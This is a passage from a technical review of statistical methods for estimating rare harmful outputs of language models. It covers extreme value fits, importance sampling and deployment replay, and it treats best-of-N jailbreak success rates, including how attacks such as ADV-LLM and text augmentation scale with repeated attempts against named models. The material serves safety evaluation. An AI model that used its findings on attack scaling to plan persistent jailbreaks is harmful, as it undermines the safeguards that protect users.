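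Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability among new prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F directly from the evaluation prompts rather than extending a fitted tail line beyond the data, as Jones and colleagues did. They present the forecast as an application of extreme value theory, though they note in an appendix that the analysis does not rely on the Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull limits.

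The forecast cannot go beyond the elicitation probability of the riskiest evaluation prompt. The estimate of F is 1 above that value, so the forecast chance is zero however many prompts users send. For very large n, the forecast chance drops from almost 100% just below that value to zero above it. The forecast therefore suits deployments of about the same size as the evaluation set.

To test the forecast, the researchers split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for up to 900 times as many queries. The forecast closely matched the deployment set at different thresholds. But a random split puts the riskiest paraphrase in the deployment set 70% of the time, and in those cases the forecast assigns zero probability to a value that occurs. The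 error may still be small, because several of the published paraphrases have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and no probability can exceed 1.

The split also makes the test easier than one on new requests. Angell and colleagues do not mention keeping paraphrases of the same request together. If they split the paraphrases individually, each request had on average 7.5 paraphrases in the evaluation set and 17.5 in the deployment set. The chance that a given request had none in the evaluation set would be 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so the deployment set almost certainly contained only new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

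A stricter test would keep all paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split. If the evaluation set held 93 of the 309 requests, a severe type of request that occurs three times in the collection would be missing from that set 34% of the time. Under the random split of paraphrases, it would almost never be missing. That easier test was still not trivial, because risk varies with wording and seven paraphrases of a request may not include the riskiest one. But its success is no evidence that the forecast would work for an unfamiliar family of prompts.

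### Rare answers to one prompt

Several other studies from 2026 estimate rare probabilities directly instead of extrapolating to them. Some keep the prompt fixed, as Angell and colleagues do, and study how the answers vary.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from statistical physics. The method cuts an answer at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors extreme answers. Combining runs that favor extreme answers to different degrees gives probabilities under the original model. The paper applies the method to a very small model trained on children's stories. It estimates how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, and how often its text is unusually probable or improbable, but neither property measures harm.

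When Yang and colleagues tested this method on events whose probabilities they had verified, it produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small steps, which make it hard to move from one kind of answer to a very different one. Their own method is a form of importance sampling in which they train a proposal distribution for each event.

To check estimates at such low probabilities, they needed events whose true probabilities were known. Estimating a probability of 10^(−9) to within 10% by counting would take about 10^11 samples. They mostly used the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output, because the model assigns that token a probability at every step. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, even from outputs that never contain it.

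The tests covered more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For single tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7), the method used over 800 times less computing power than counting, including the computing power needed to train the proposal. Still, on the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were only within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Training a proposal to produce a known token is also much easier than making it cover every way an answer could be harmful.

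Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs without a proposal distribution. They pause many partly written answers at regular intervals, copy those in sparsely populated groups and drop some of those in crowded ones. They group answers by the model's internal activity or by the judge's score so far. Each answer carries a weight, and copying or dropping answers leaves a group's total weight unchanged, so the final estimate is correct on average however they choose the groups.

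They also retested Angell and colleagues' method on three StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The table gives the error of the five-run average. The last column gives the typical error that plain counting would have with the same samples, calculated from the elicitation probabilities.

| Topic | Elicitation probability | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method | Plain counting |
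|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.026 | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 0.038 | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beat counting, so these events are too common for a good test. The retest may also be unfair to the older method. Its proposal is supposed to make harmful answers more frequent, but it gave them less often than the original model did on the first two requests (2.3% against 2.6%, and 1.9% against 3.8%). On a rarer event, a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version of the new method needed about half as many samples as counting.

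The new method has a clearer advantage when evaluators change their definition of harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 0.00004 to 0.00029. With the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its proposal had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition. Most versions of the new method were within about 2% of the true value.

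### Rare prompts

Other studies estimate how often a model fails across a distribution of prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmarks that models have almost solved, gradually concentrating the samples on inputs the model tends to get wrong. For models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs, the estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Counting failures would take roughly 10 to 100 million inputs to be as precise.

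Eshra and colleagues reach rare prompts in stages, using only the model's answers. They generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the most extreme answers, vary those to get new prompts with answers at least as extreme, and repeat. Each stage multiplies the probability of drawing such a prompt by 0.1. With 3,700 queries, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, exceeds 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in 3,000. Sampling 3,700 prompts at random would have found about one such answer.

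This estimate depends heavily on how they construct the prompts, which they build from the vocabulary of a second model. When they changed that second model, the estimated probability of severe repetition by Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.05 to 0.0009. They compared their method with counting in only four cases, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities over successive levels, to estimate the probabilities of specific harmful outputs in the range 10^(−5) to 10^(−9). It proposes a family of proper scoring rules for comparing such estimates. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

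### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays past conversations, so it uses real traffic instead of a constructed distribution. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the tracked categories and releases.

The method loses resolution for rare behaviors. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

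Finding an unknown kind of misbehavior takes more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects a new behavior if it occurs at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A 99.5% chance of at least ten occurrences requires an expected count of about 20, which gives their limit of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000.

Predictions can already be poor near these limits. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the measured rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted a smaller rise, from 0.7 to 1.3, although the measured rates are based on very few cases.

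Williams and colleagues exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from enterprise customers and outside developers, so even a larger sample would not reveal a severe prompt family found only there. For rare failures in the traffic they do cover, they suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards, a form of importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that a new model's abilities make possible but old conversations do not trigger.

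### Many prompts or many answers

In the worked example, sampling each prompt many times on a fixed budget made a test more likely to miss family B, which supplies one prompt in 10,000. Angell and colleagues collected 3.13 million answers from each model, but to only 313 requests. If those requests were a random sample of the traffic in the example, the chance of including any from family B would be 3%.

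A replay of 700,000 conversations with one answer each would include about 70 prompts from family B. Only about one in 800 answers to B prompts scores above 20, so there is about a 9% chance that any of the 70 answers does. If the tester could pick out the 70 prompts and sample 500 answers to each, about 45 of the 35,000 answers would score above 20.

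## Success rates when every request is tried many times

An attacker who gets a refusal can try the same request again, perhaps hundreds of times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of harmful requests that will produce at least one harmful answer when each is tried N times, which they call the attack success rate at N. Angell and colleagues had already found from their counts that this rate rises much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally risky. Feng and colleagues therefore model the differences between requests directly, by fitting a Beta distribution to success probabilities rather than an extreme value distribution to severity scores.

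### How a power law arises

Suppose a request has success probability θ on every attempt, where success means a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the request remains unbroken after N of them with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. Now let θ vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

Here B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. A smaller α means more requests have success probabilities near 0, and a smaller β means more have probabilities near 1. The mean is α/(α + β).

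To find the share of all requests that remain unbroken, average (1 − θ)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N only replaces β by β + N in the exponent, so the average is a ratio of two constants:

B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large N the last ratio is close to N^(−α), so

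unbroken share ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The average curve across requests follows a power law even though each request's curve is exponential, because the easy requests succeed in the early tries and only the resistant ones remain.

For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values Feng and colleagues use in their simulations, the mean success probability is 9.1%.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken, Beta distribution | Unbroken, all requests at 9.1% |
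|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 4% | practically none |

About 12% of these requests have a success probability below one in 1,000 per attempt. Requests that still fail after 1,000 attempts succeed on average once in 2,500 further tries. It takes about 6,600 attempts per request for 95% of all requests to succeed at least once, and about 370,000 for 99%. If every request had the mean probability, it would take 32 and 49 attempts.

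A small α therefore means the success rate rises slowly. Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, which contradicts their own formula.

### Overstated and understated risk

Ignoring the differences between requests overstates risk here. The chance that all N tries fail, (1 − θ)^N, is a convex function of θ, so its average over different requests is never below its value at the average θ. With families A and B, ignoring the hidden family instead made the worst output look too mild.

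The errors go in opposite directions because the two measures depend on opposite ends of the distribution. A return level depends on the most severe outputs, even if few prompts produce them. The attack success rate counts each request once, however badly the model fails on it, so after many attempts only the most resistant requests can still change the rate. In the Beta model, α describes the resistant end of the distribution. The highest success probability among many requests, which is closer to what Jones and colleagues forecast, depends mainly on β. In the example, one request in 1,000 succeeds on more than about 74% of attempts.

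Differences between requests may not affect the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Feng and colleagues consider an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with the mean probability, so the attacker has a 0.007% chance of failing 100 times in a row. An attacker who uses all 100 attempts on one randomly chosen request has a 26% chance of failing every time.

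### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They combined three attack methods (text augmentation, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1) with two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request, then used 100 random attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

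The number of successes k in n attempts follows a Beta-binomial distribution:

P(k) = [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × B(α + k, β + n − k)/B(α, β).

The researchers chose the α and β that made the observed counts most likely. For their best forecast, they multiplied the measured share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α, so the forecast used only α from the fit.

Their baseline used each request's observed success rate as its true success probability, so it predicts that a request that fails 100 times out of 100 will never break. In the worked example, about 60% of the requests that survive 100 attempts break before 1,000. The baseline would therefore understate the risk, forecasting a success rate of 74% at 1,000 attempts when the true rate is 89%. Treating all requests as identical overstates the risk instead.

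Across the twelve combinations, the new method's average error was 1.66 percentage points and the baseline's was 12.04. The paper's abstract gives 1.66, but its introduction gives 1.25. The abstract is right, because the twelve published errors average 1.66. In a separate comparison of test sizes, the paper reports errors of 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting, and does not explain why these differ from 1.66 and 12.04.

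Half of the twelve success rates exceeded 97% by 1,000 attempts, which left little room for forecast error. In the other six cases, the average error was 2.5 percentage points. Even a small error in percentage points can be large relative to the share of requests still unbroken. For Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench judge, the forecast share of unbroken requests was 0.29%, about ten times the actual 0.03%. The success rate forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve cases, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge but cannot yet explain.

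The model does explain why the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than text augmentation on a single attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. The fitted distribution for ADV-LLM has a mean of 27% and an α of 0.16, while the one for text augmentation has a mean of 15% and an α of 0.37. With these values, the predicted success rates cross at about nine attempts. Ranking the two attacks by single-attempt success would therefore miss that text augmentation is more dangerous when an attacker can try many times.

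Testing more requests can help more than making more attempts on each one. With a budget of 10,000 attempts and the α and β of the worked example, Feng and colleagues found that about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α.

### When the Beta distribution does not fit

The Beta distribution passed statistical tests in nine of the twelve cases, was borderline in one, and was clearly rejected in two. Feng and colleagues suggest that in the last three cases too many requests almost always fail or almost always succeed. A Beta distribution can peak at both ends when α and β are both below 1, but it cannot represent two separate clusters elsewhere.

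Suppose 90% of requests succeed with probability 0.1 and the other 10% with probability 0.0001. The mean is again 9%. Even if the tester knew every probability exactly, the best-fitting Beta distribution would have α = 0.98 and β = 10.3.

| Attempts per request | Truly unbroken | Unbroken according to the Beta fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 0.12% |
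| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 0.013% |

The fit looks excellent at 100 attempts but is wrong by a factor of eight at 1,000. It overstates the attacker's success until requests in the resistant cluster start to succeed, and then understates it. More attempts per request would not fix this. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already used the Beta-binomial model for such forecasts, and notes that the forecast need not approach the true rate even with unlimited sampling.

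An older method, fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes, has a similar weakness. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the unbroken share may be a sum of two power laws, the smaller of which falls more slowly. For example, if the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.99/N + 0.01/N^0.2, the first term makes up 94% of it after ten attempts, but the second is larger beyond about 300. An analyst who saw only the first term would underestimate the unbroken share at 10,000 attempts by a factor of about 17. This is the same problem as with families A and B, except that the hidden group is unusually resistant instead of unusually dangerous.

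Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts follows a power law, N^(−α), for large N if and only if the density of success probabilities θ behaves like θ^(α−1) near zero. The rest of the distribution affects only how soon the power law sets in. This explains why the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law in an earlier experiment. Every request broke within the allowed number of attempts, so the set contained none of the extremely resistant requests that produce a power law.

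Some requests may never break, for instance because a filter always blocks them. If a share π of requests has a success probability of exactly zero, the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula for this case, but a tester can hardly tell a request that never breaks from one that breaks very rarely. ADV-LLM left 25% of requests unbroken after 1,000 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini. With the fitted α of 0.16, that share would fall to 8% after a million attempts, whereas it would stay at 25% if the remaining requests were unbreakable.

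*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tests the Beta model most directly, using at most 100 variations of each request to forecast results at 10,000. The experiment used a random-noise attack on two Qwen2.5 models and 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. Biroli compared the Beta distribution with a model in which success probabilities are approximately log-normal. Log-normal forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Beta forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger one.

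A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with per-attempt success rates near zero than any power law, so the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, N. In the data, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without leveling off. A forecast with a fixed exponent predicts that too many requests will remain unbroken, which could explain why Feng and colleagues mostly underestimated the success rate.

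These results depend on automated judges. In a human audit of the smaller model, only 14% of the answers that the main judge had flagged were actually harmful. The ranking of the two models stayed the same with a stricter judge and when Biroli required both judges to agree, so it is more trustworthy than the success rates themselves.

### Polynomial or exponential growth

A forecast for very large N also depends on whether the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derive a formula that covers both possibilities:

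unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C is a constant. The highest probability of a safe answer that any request can approach is e^(−μ). If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the formula reduces to a power law (for a Beta distribution, ν equals α). If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

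A small minimum chance of success per attempt can be hard to notice when there are few attempts. Suppose every attempt in the worked example had an additional, independent one in 1,000 chance of success. The share of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts would be 24% instead of 26%. After 1,000 attempts it would be 4% instead of 11%, and after 10,000 it would be 0.0002% instead of 4%.

Halder and colleagues found that, without an attack, the success rate grew roughly polynomially with the number of tries. Two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, could add an exponential factor. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

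Biroli offers a simpler explanation for such bends. Any benchmark has a finite number of requests, so its average curve is a sum of finitely many exponentials. Once nearly all the other requests have succeeded, the hardest one determines the curve, which becomes exponential even if the wider population of requests follows a different law. For the smaller Qwen model, this happened after only about 100 attempts with the main judge. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the bend came after more attempts as the subsets grew, as this explanation predicts.

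This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli tested neither their attacks nor their models. Under either explanation, a strong attack makes the bend appear at smaller N, because it makes the hardest request in the benchmark easier to break. Repeating the attacks on larger sets of requests could show which explanation is right. If the bend kept moving to larger N, the size of the benchmark would be the cause, whereas a bend that stayed in place would mean that even the hardest requests have a minimum chance of being broken, and that an attacker with enough attempts could break nearly all of them.

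## Testing whether groups can share a fit, and combining those that cannot

An evaluator who can label prompts by family can compare the families' tails to test whether one extreme value distribution suits them all. The evaluator can then decide how much of the fit the families should share, and combine the fits into one return level for the deployed mix. Suppose the evaluator has sampled each family separately and divided each family's outputs into blocks. The blocks must be the same size for every family because the location of a fitted GEV distribution depends on block size.

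### Plots before tests

A useful first step is to plot each family's sorted maxima separately on the axes hydrologists use for floods. With blocks of 1,000, family A's points lie near a line with slope 1 and family B's near a line with slope 3. A family whose points curve may have a nonzero shape parameter.

The evaluator can then refit with larger blocks and see whether the estimated shape settles, though it may not even without a mixture. Blanchet and Murthy drew 100 values from a single distribution with a true shape of 1/3, and their fits gave 0.11 with blocks of 5, 0.22 with blocks of 10 and 0.72 with blocks of 15. The last fit had only six maxima. Drift in the estimate is therefore a sign of mixing only if it exceeds the sampling error.

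A third plot shows which family supplies the highest scores, after weighting each family by its share of traffic. A family whose contribution rises with the score, as family B's does, will matter more in deployment than in the test. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2024), in *Heterogeneous extremes in the presence of random covariates and censoring*, prove more generally that, for heavy tails, the proportion of exceedances from groups with less than the largest shape parameter tends to zero as the threshold rises.

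A good fit to the combined data can't replace these checks. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) includes an equal mixture of two generalized Pareto distributions with shapes 0 and 0.4. In a large sample, the quantiles of this mixture closely matched those of a single fitted distribution, but above a high enough threshold, nearly all exceedances come from the component with shape 0.4.

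### The likelihood-ratio test

To test whether k families share one GEV distribution, the evaluator fits a separate distribution to each family's maxima and adds up the log-likelihoods. The evaluator then fits a single distribution to all the maxima, which gives a lower log-likelihood. If the families do share one distribution, twice the difference between these log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3(k − 1) degrees of freedom, the number of extra parameters in the separate fits. For two families, the result is significant at the 5% level if twice the difference exceeds 7.8. For 19 families, the number of topics in the Claude study, the threshold is 72.2.

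With enough data, this test will reject almost any set of real families, because their typical maxima are bound to differ somewhat. Knowing whether the shapes differ is more useful for extrapolation, so the evaluator can compare the separate fits with a model in which each family has its own location and scale but all share one shape. This comparison has k − 1 degrees of freedom.

The test can miss differences in shape that are large enough to change return levels substantially. With 200 maxima from each of two families, it would detect a difference in shape of 0.1 around a shape of zero only about 30% of the time. Testing all three parameters together lowers this to about 23% if the locations and scales are equal. In the first worked example, changing the shape from 0 to 0.1 raised the billion-output level from 20.7 to 36.7. An evaluator who finds no significant difference should therefore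 still report the return levels from both fitted models.

The chi-square approximation is also poor in small samples. *Small-sample likelihood inference in extreme-value regression models* (2012) tested it with 15 observations and a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood-ratio test rejected a true hypothesis 16.6% of the time, and the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error, rejected it 22.2% of the time. An adjusted likelihood-ratio test had a false alarm rate of 10.0%.

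The evaluator can also set the limit for significance by simulation. They simulate many sets of families from the model with shared parameters, using the real sample sizes, and repeat the test on each set. The limit is the value that 5% of the simulated statistics exceed. *Trend detection in GEV models* (2019) set its limits from 10,000 simulations because the false alarm rates of its likelihood-ratio tests differed widely.

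### Other tests of equal tails

Traffic may also change over time, in which case the evaluator does not know in advance where one group ends and the next begins. *Detecting distributional changes in samples of independent block maxima* (2015) tests for a change at an unknown point in a series of maxima, with separate tests for location, scale and shape. In simulations, the tests for location and scale rarely detected a change in shape alone, so an analyst needs all three. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the paper suggests concluding that there was a change only if at least one of the three p-values is below about 1.7%, a third of 5%. The tests that worked best at moderate shape values gave too many false alarms when the shape was 0.5 or more.

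To break ties, which are common when a judge model gives rounded scores, the same study adds a small random amount to every observation. It repeats the test on 1,000 such samples and reports the lowest and highest p-values. If these lead to different conclusions, the data are too coarse to support either.

With many families, some will look unusual by chance. *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) tests many positive shapes at once against specified values. With p families and k exceedances from each, the test's power approaches 1 in large samples if at least one shape differs from its specified value by a little more than √(2 log p / k), as a fraction of that value. With 500 exceedances per family, this threshold is about 11% for 20 families and 19% for 10,000. Adding families therefore reduces power only slightly, provided each has enough exceedances.

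Samples from different groups may also be dependent, for example when two models answer the same prompts. *Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula* (2024) presents a bootstrap test of equal tail heaviness that does not require the analyst to know how the two series depend on each other.

### Between one fit and many

The evaluator can let the families share all, part or none of the fit. The table lists the main options, with the number of parameters each needs for ten families.

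| Model | What the families share | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single fit | The whole distribution | 3 |
| Index flood | The distribution after dividing by a family's typical score | 12 |
| Proportional tails | The tail, up to a constant factor in probability | 12 |
| Common shape | The shape only | 21 |
| Separate fits | Nothing | 30 |

The common-shape model assumes only that the families' tails are of the same type. Morozov (2023), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, found that the tails of firm productivity were similar in denser and less dense areas after adjusting for differences in mean and variance. The model fails if one family has a heavier tail, because its shape is then averaged with those of the others.

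*A regional Bayesian POT model for flood frequency analysis* (2008) describes the index flood model, which hydrologists have long used. The model assumes that rivers in a region have the same flood distribution once each river's floods are divided by a typical flood for that river. Families A and B satisfy this assumption exactly, because B's scores divided by 3 have the same distribution as A's. An evaluator could therefore estimate the shape from A's plentiful outputs and use B's only to find the factor of 3. But if the assumption holds on one severity scale, it will generally fail after a transform such as the logit.

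The same study warns that rivers with similar basins can have different flood statistics. The tails for prompts on similar topics may likewise differ. Before pooling sites, hydrologists usually apply a test by Hosking and Wallis, which compares the sites' L-moments, summary statistics that are robust to extreme values. *Fast and direct nonparametric procedures in the L-moment homogeneity test* (2016) calls this the reference test, but objects that it requires modeling choices an analyst should make only after knowing whether the sites can be pooled.

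### Proportional tails

Statisticians use the term heteroscedastic extremes for groups whose tails differ only by a constant factor. Let c_j be the limit, as s rises, of

P(score > s in family j) / P(score > s in all traffic).

If every c_j is positive, all families have the same shape and share any upper limit. As in Berman's model, one output from a family with c_j = 4 counts as four average outputs in the tail. To forecast for a new mix of traffic, the evaluator only has to average the constants, weighted by the new shares, and multiply the number of outputs by the result.

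Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes*, let the constant depend on many attributes of an observation, which for prompts could include topic, language and length. They keep the shape common to all observations because it is the hardest feature of a tail to estimate. The precision of their method depends on the number of extreme observations, not the size of the full data set. Bücher and Jennessen (2022), in *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes*, extend the framework to dependent series, such as successive replies in a conversation, and give a bootstrap test of whether the constant changes over time.

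The tails of families A and B are not proportional. The ratio for B is about 156 at a score of 7.6 and 5,000 at 13.8, and it approaches a constant of 10,000, while the ratio for A falls to zero. An evaluator who estimated B's constant at 7.6 would therefore understate it by a factor of 64. Repeating the estimate at several thresholds would reveal the problem if enough outputs from B score above the higher thresholds.

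### Different shapes, and pulling them together

Models for heterogeneous extremes do not assume that all observations share one shape parameter. In *EVIboost for the Estimation of Extreme Value Index under Heterogeneous Extremes*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2022) predict each observation's shape parameter from its attributes by combining many small decision trees. They report better predictions in simulations than with a standard regression. The method covers only positive shape parameters, and applying it to language models would require extreme observations from every relevant kind of prompt.

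With few maxima per family, separate shapes are mostly noise. Twenty maxima give a shape near zero with a standard error of about 0.15. A hierarchical model reduces this noise by assuming that the families' true shapes are themselves drawn from a common distribution. If that distribution has variance τ² and a family's own estimate has variance v, the model gives the estimate a weight of

τ² / (τ² + v)

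and the average across families the remaining weight. Suppose the true shapes have a standard deviation of 0.1. A family with 20 maxima then gets a weight of 0.29 on its own estimate, and one with 200 maxima gets 0.81. If the small family's estimate is 0.4 and the average is 0, the model reports 0.12.

Pooling lowers the average error across families, but it can hide the family the evaluator is looking for. A rare family with an unusually heavy tail has few maxima, so the model pulls its estimate strongly towards those of the harmless majority. The evaluator should therefore also report the estimate without pooling, especially for families that they have an independent reason to expect severe outputs from.

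### Weighted pooling and its tests

*Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler, 2021) estimates each group's shape separately, then combines the estimates with weights that minimize the variance or the mean squared error. In the paper's simulations, the pooled estimates performed virtually as well as estimates from the combined raw data. Each group has to report only its estimate and two sample sizes, at least if the groups are independent. In principle, developers could pool evidence about tails this way without exchanging dangerous transcripts.

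Before pooling, they recommend testing whether the shapes are equal. For independent groups with estimates γ_j from k_j exceedances, the statistic is

Λ = k_1 (γ_1 − γ)²/γ_1² + k_2 (γ_2 − γ)²/γ_2² + …,

where γ is the pooled estimate with minimum variance. If m groups have equal shapes, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A second test checks whether the extreme quantiles themselves are equal, which is necessary before pooling those. Both tests require heavy tails.

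Replacing each exponential score s with e^s gives a heavy-tailed score whose shape equals the scale of s, so the test can be applied to families A and B. Suppose the evaluator labels the prompts in the random test of 200,000 outputs, then uses the 100 highest scores from A and all 20 scores from B. If the estimates equal the true values of 1 and 3, the pooled estimate is 1.04 and Λ is 8.7, well above the 5% limit of 3.8. Allowing for random variation in B's estimate, the test would detect the difference about 97% of the time. Block maxima from the same outputs include fewer than two from B.

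The labels work so well here partly because B's scores are exponential throughout, so the evaluator can estimate B's tail from its ordinary outputs. Real severity scores may behave differently at ordinary and extreme levels, in which case the evaluator would need many more outputs from B.

### One return level from several fits

Once each family has a fitted distribution, the evaluator can combine them as hydrologists combine causes of floods. Let G_j be the distribution fitted to blocks of b outputs from family j, and let w_j be the family's expected share of traffic. A deployment block of n outputs contains about w_j n outputs from the family, so the family's highest score stays at or below z with probability G_j(z)^(w_j n/b). The return level for m deployment blocks is the z that solves

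G_1(z)^(w_1 n/b) × G_2(z)^(w_2 n/b) × … = 1 − 1/m.

Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the product into a sum:

w_1 v_1(z) + w_2 v_2(z) + … = −(b/n) × log(1 − 1/m),

where v_j(z) = −log G_j(z), which for a GEV distribution is (1 + ξ_j(z − μ_j)/σ_j)^(−1/ξ_j). The left side falls as z rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

For families A and B, with b and n both 1,000 and m one million, the equation is

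0.9999 × e^(−(z − 6.9)) + 0.0001 × e^(−(z − 20.7)/3) = 0.000001.

The solution is 34.5, the true level. At that score, v_B is 0.01, so 34.5 is only the 100-block return level of B's own distribution. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate B's 100-block level rather than its million-block level, and a test with a few hundred blocks of B's outputs would cover this range without extrapolation.

If a family's estimated shape is negative, its fitted distribution has a ceiling, above which v_j is zero and the family adds nothing to the calculated risk. When the interval for the shape includes zero, the evaluator should also solve the equation with the shape set to zero.

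### Errors in a rare family's share

Errors in the traffic shares cause errors in the combined level. When B dominates, the billion-output level is 3 log(w_B × 10^9), so a tenfold error in B's share shifts it by 6.9, as noted earlier. With a positive shape parameter, the error grows with the level. At a shape of 0.25, a tenfold error in the share would change very high levels by a factor of about 1.8.

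A modest sample of real traffic narrows this range considerably. If 100,000 labeled prompts include ten from B, the 95% interval for B's share runs from 0.000048 to 0.000184. That gives return levels from 32.3 to 36.4, not counting uncertainty about B's tail.

Labeling errors can distort the return level more than sampling error does. If a classifier wrongly assigns one in 1,000 of A's prompts to B, B seems eleven times as common as it is. Combining that inflated share with a tail estimated from carefully chosen B prompts would raise the return level by 7.2. Using the same classifier to select the outputs for B's fit would largely cancel the error, because most of those outputs would come from A, but B's fit would then again be based on a mixture.

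### Intervals for the combined level

A symmetric interval would understate the danger, as with the Venezuelan rainfall. Intervals based on a standard error can also be unreliable. In simulations for *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020), estimates of the shape parameter were unbiased and normally distributed, but Wald tests based on them still rejected true values too often.

A profile-likelihood interval need not be symmetric around the estimate. For each candidate return level, the evaluator finds the parameters that best fit the data while giving exactly that level. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. With several families, the likelihood should also include the labeled traffic counts, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about each family's share of traffic.

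The bootstrap is often easier. The evaluator draws prompts with replacement within each family, rebuilds the blocks, refits the distributions, redraws the traffic counts and solves for the combined level. Repeating this a thousand times or more gives a distribution of levels that provides the interval.

Resampling must draw whole prompts, each with all its answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a test samples 100 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. If severity depended almost entirely on the prompt, resampling individual answers would treat about 2,000 independent observations as 200,000 and make the interval about ten times too narrow.

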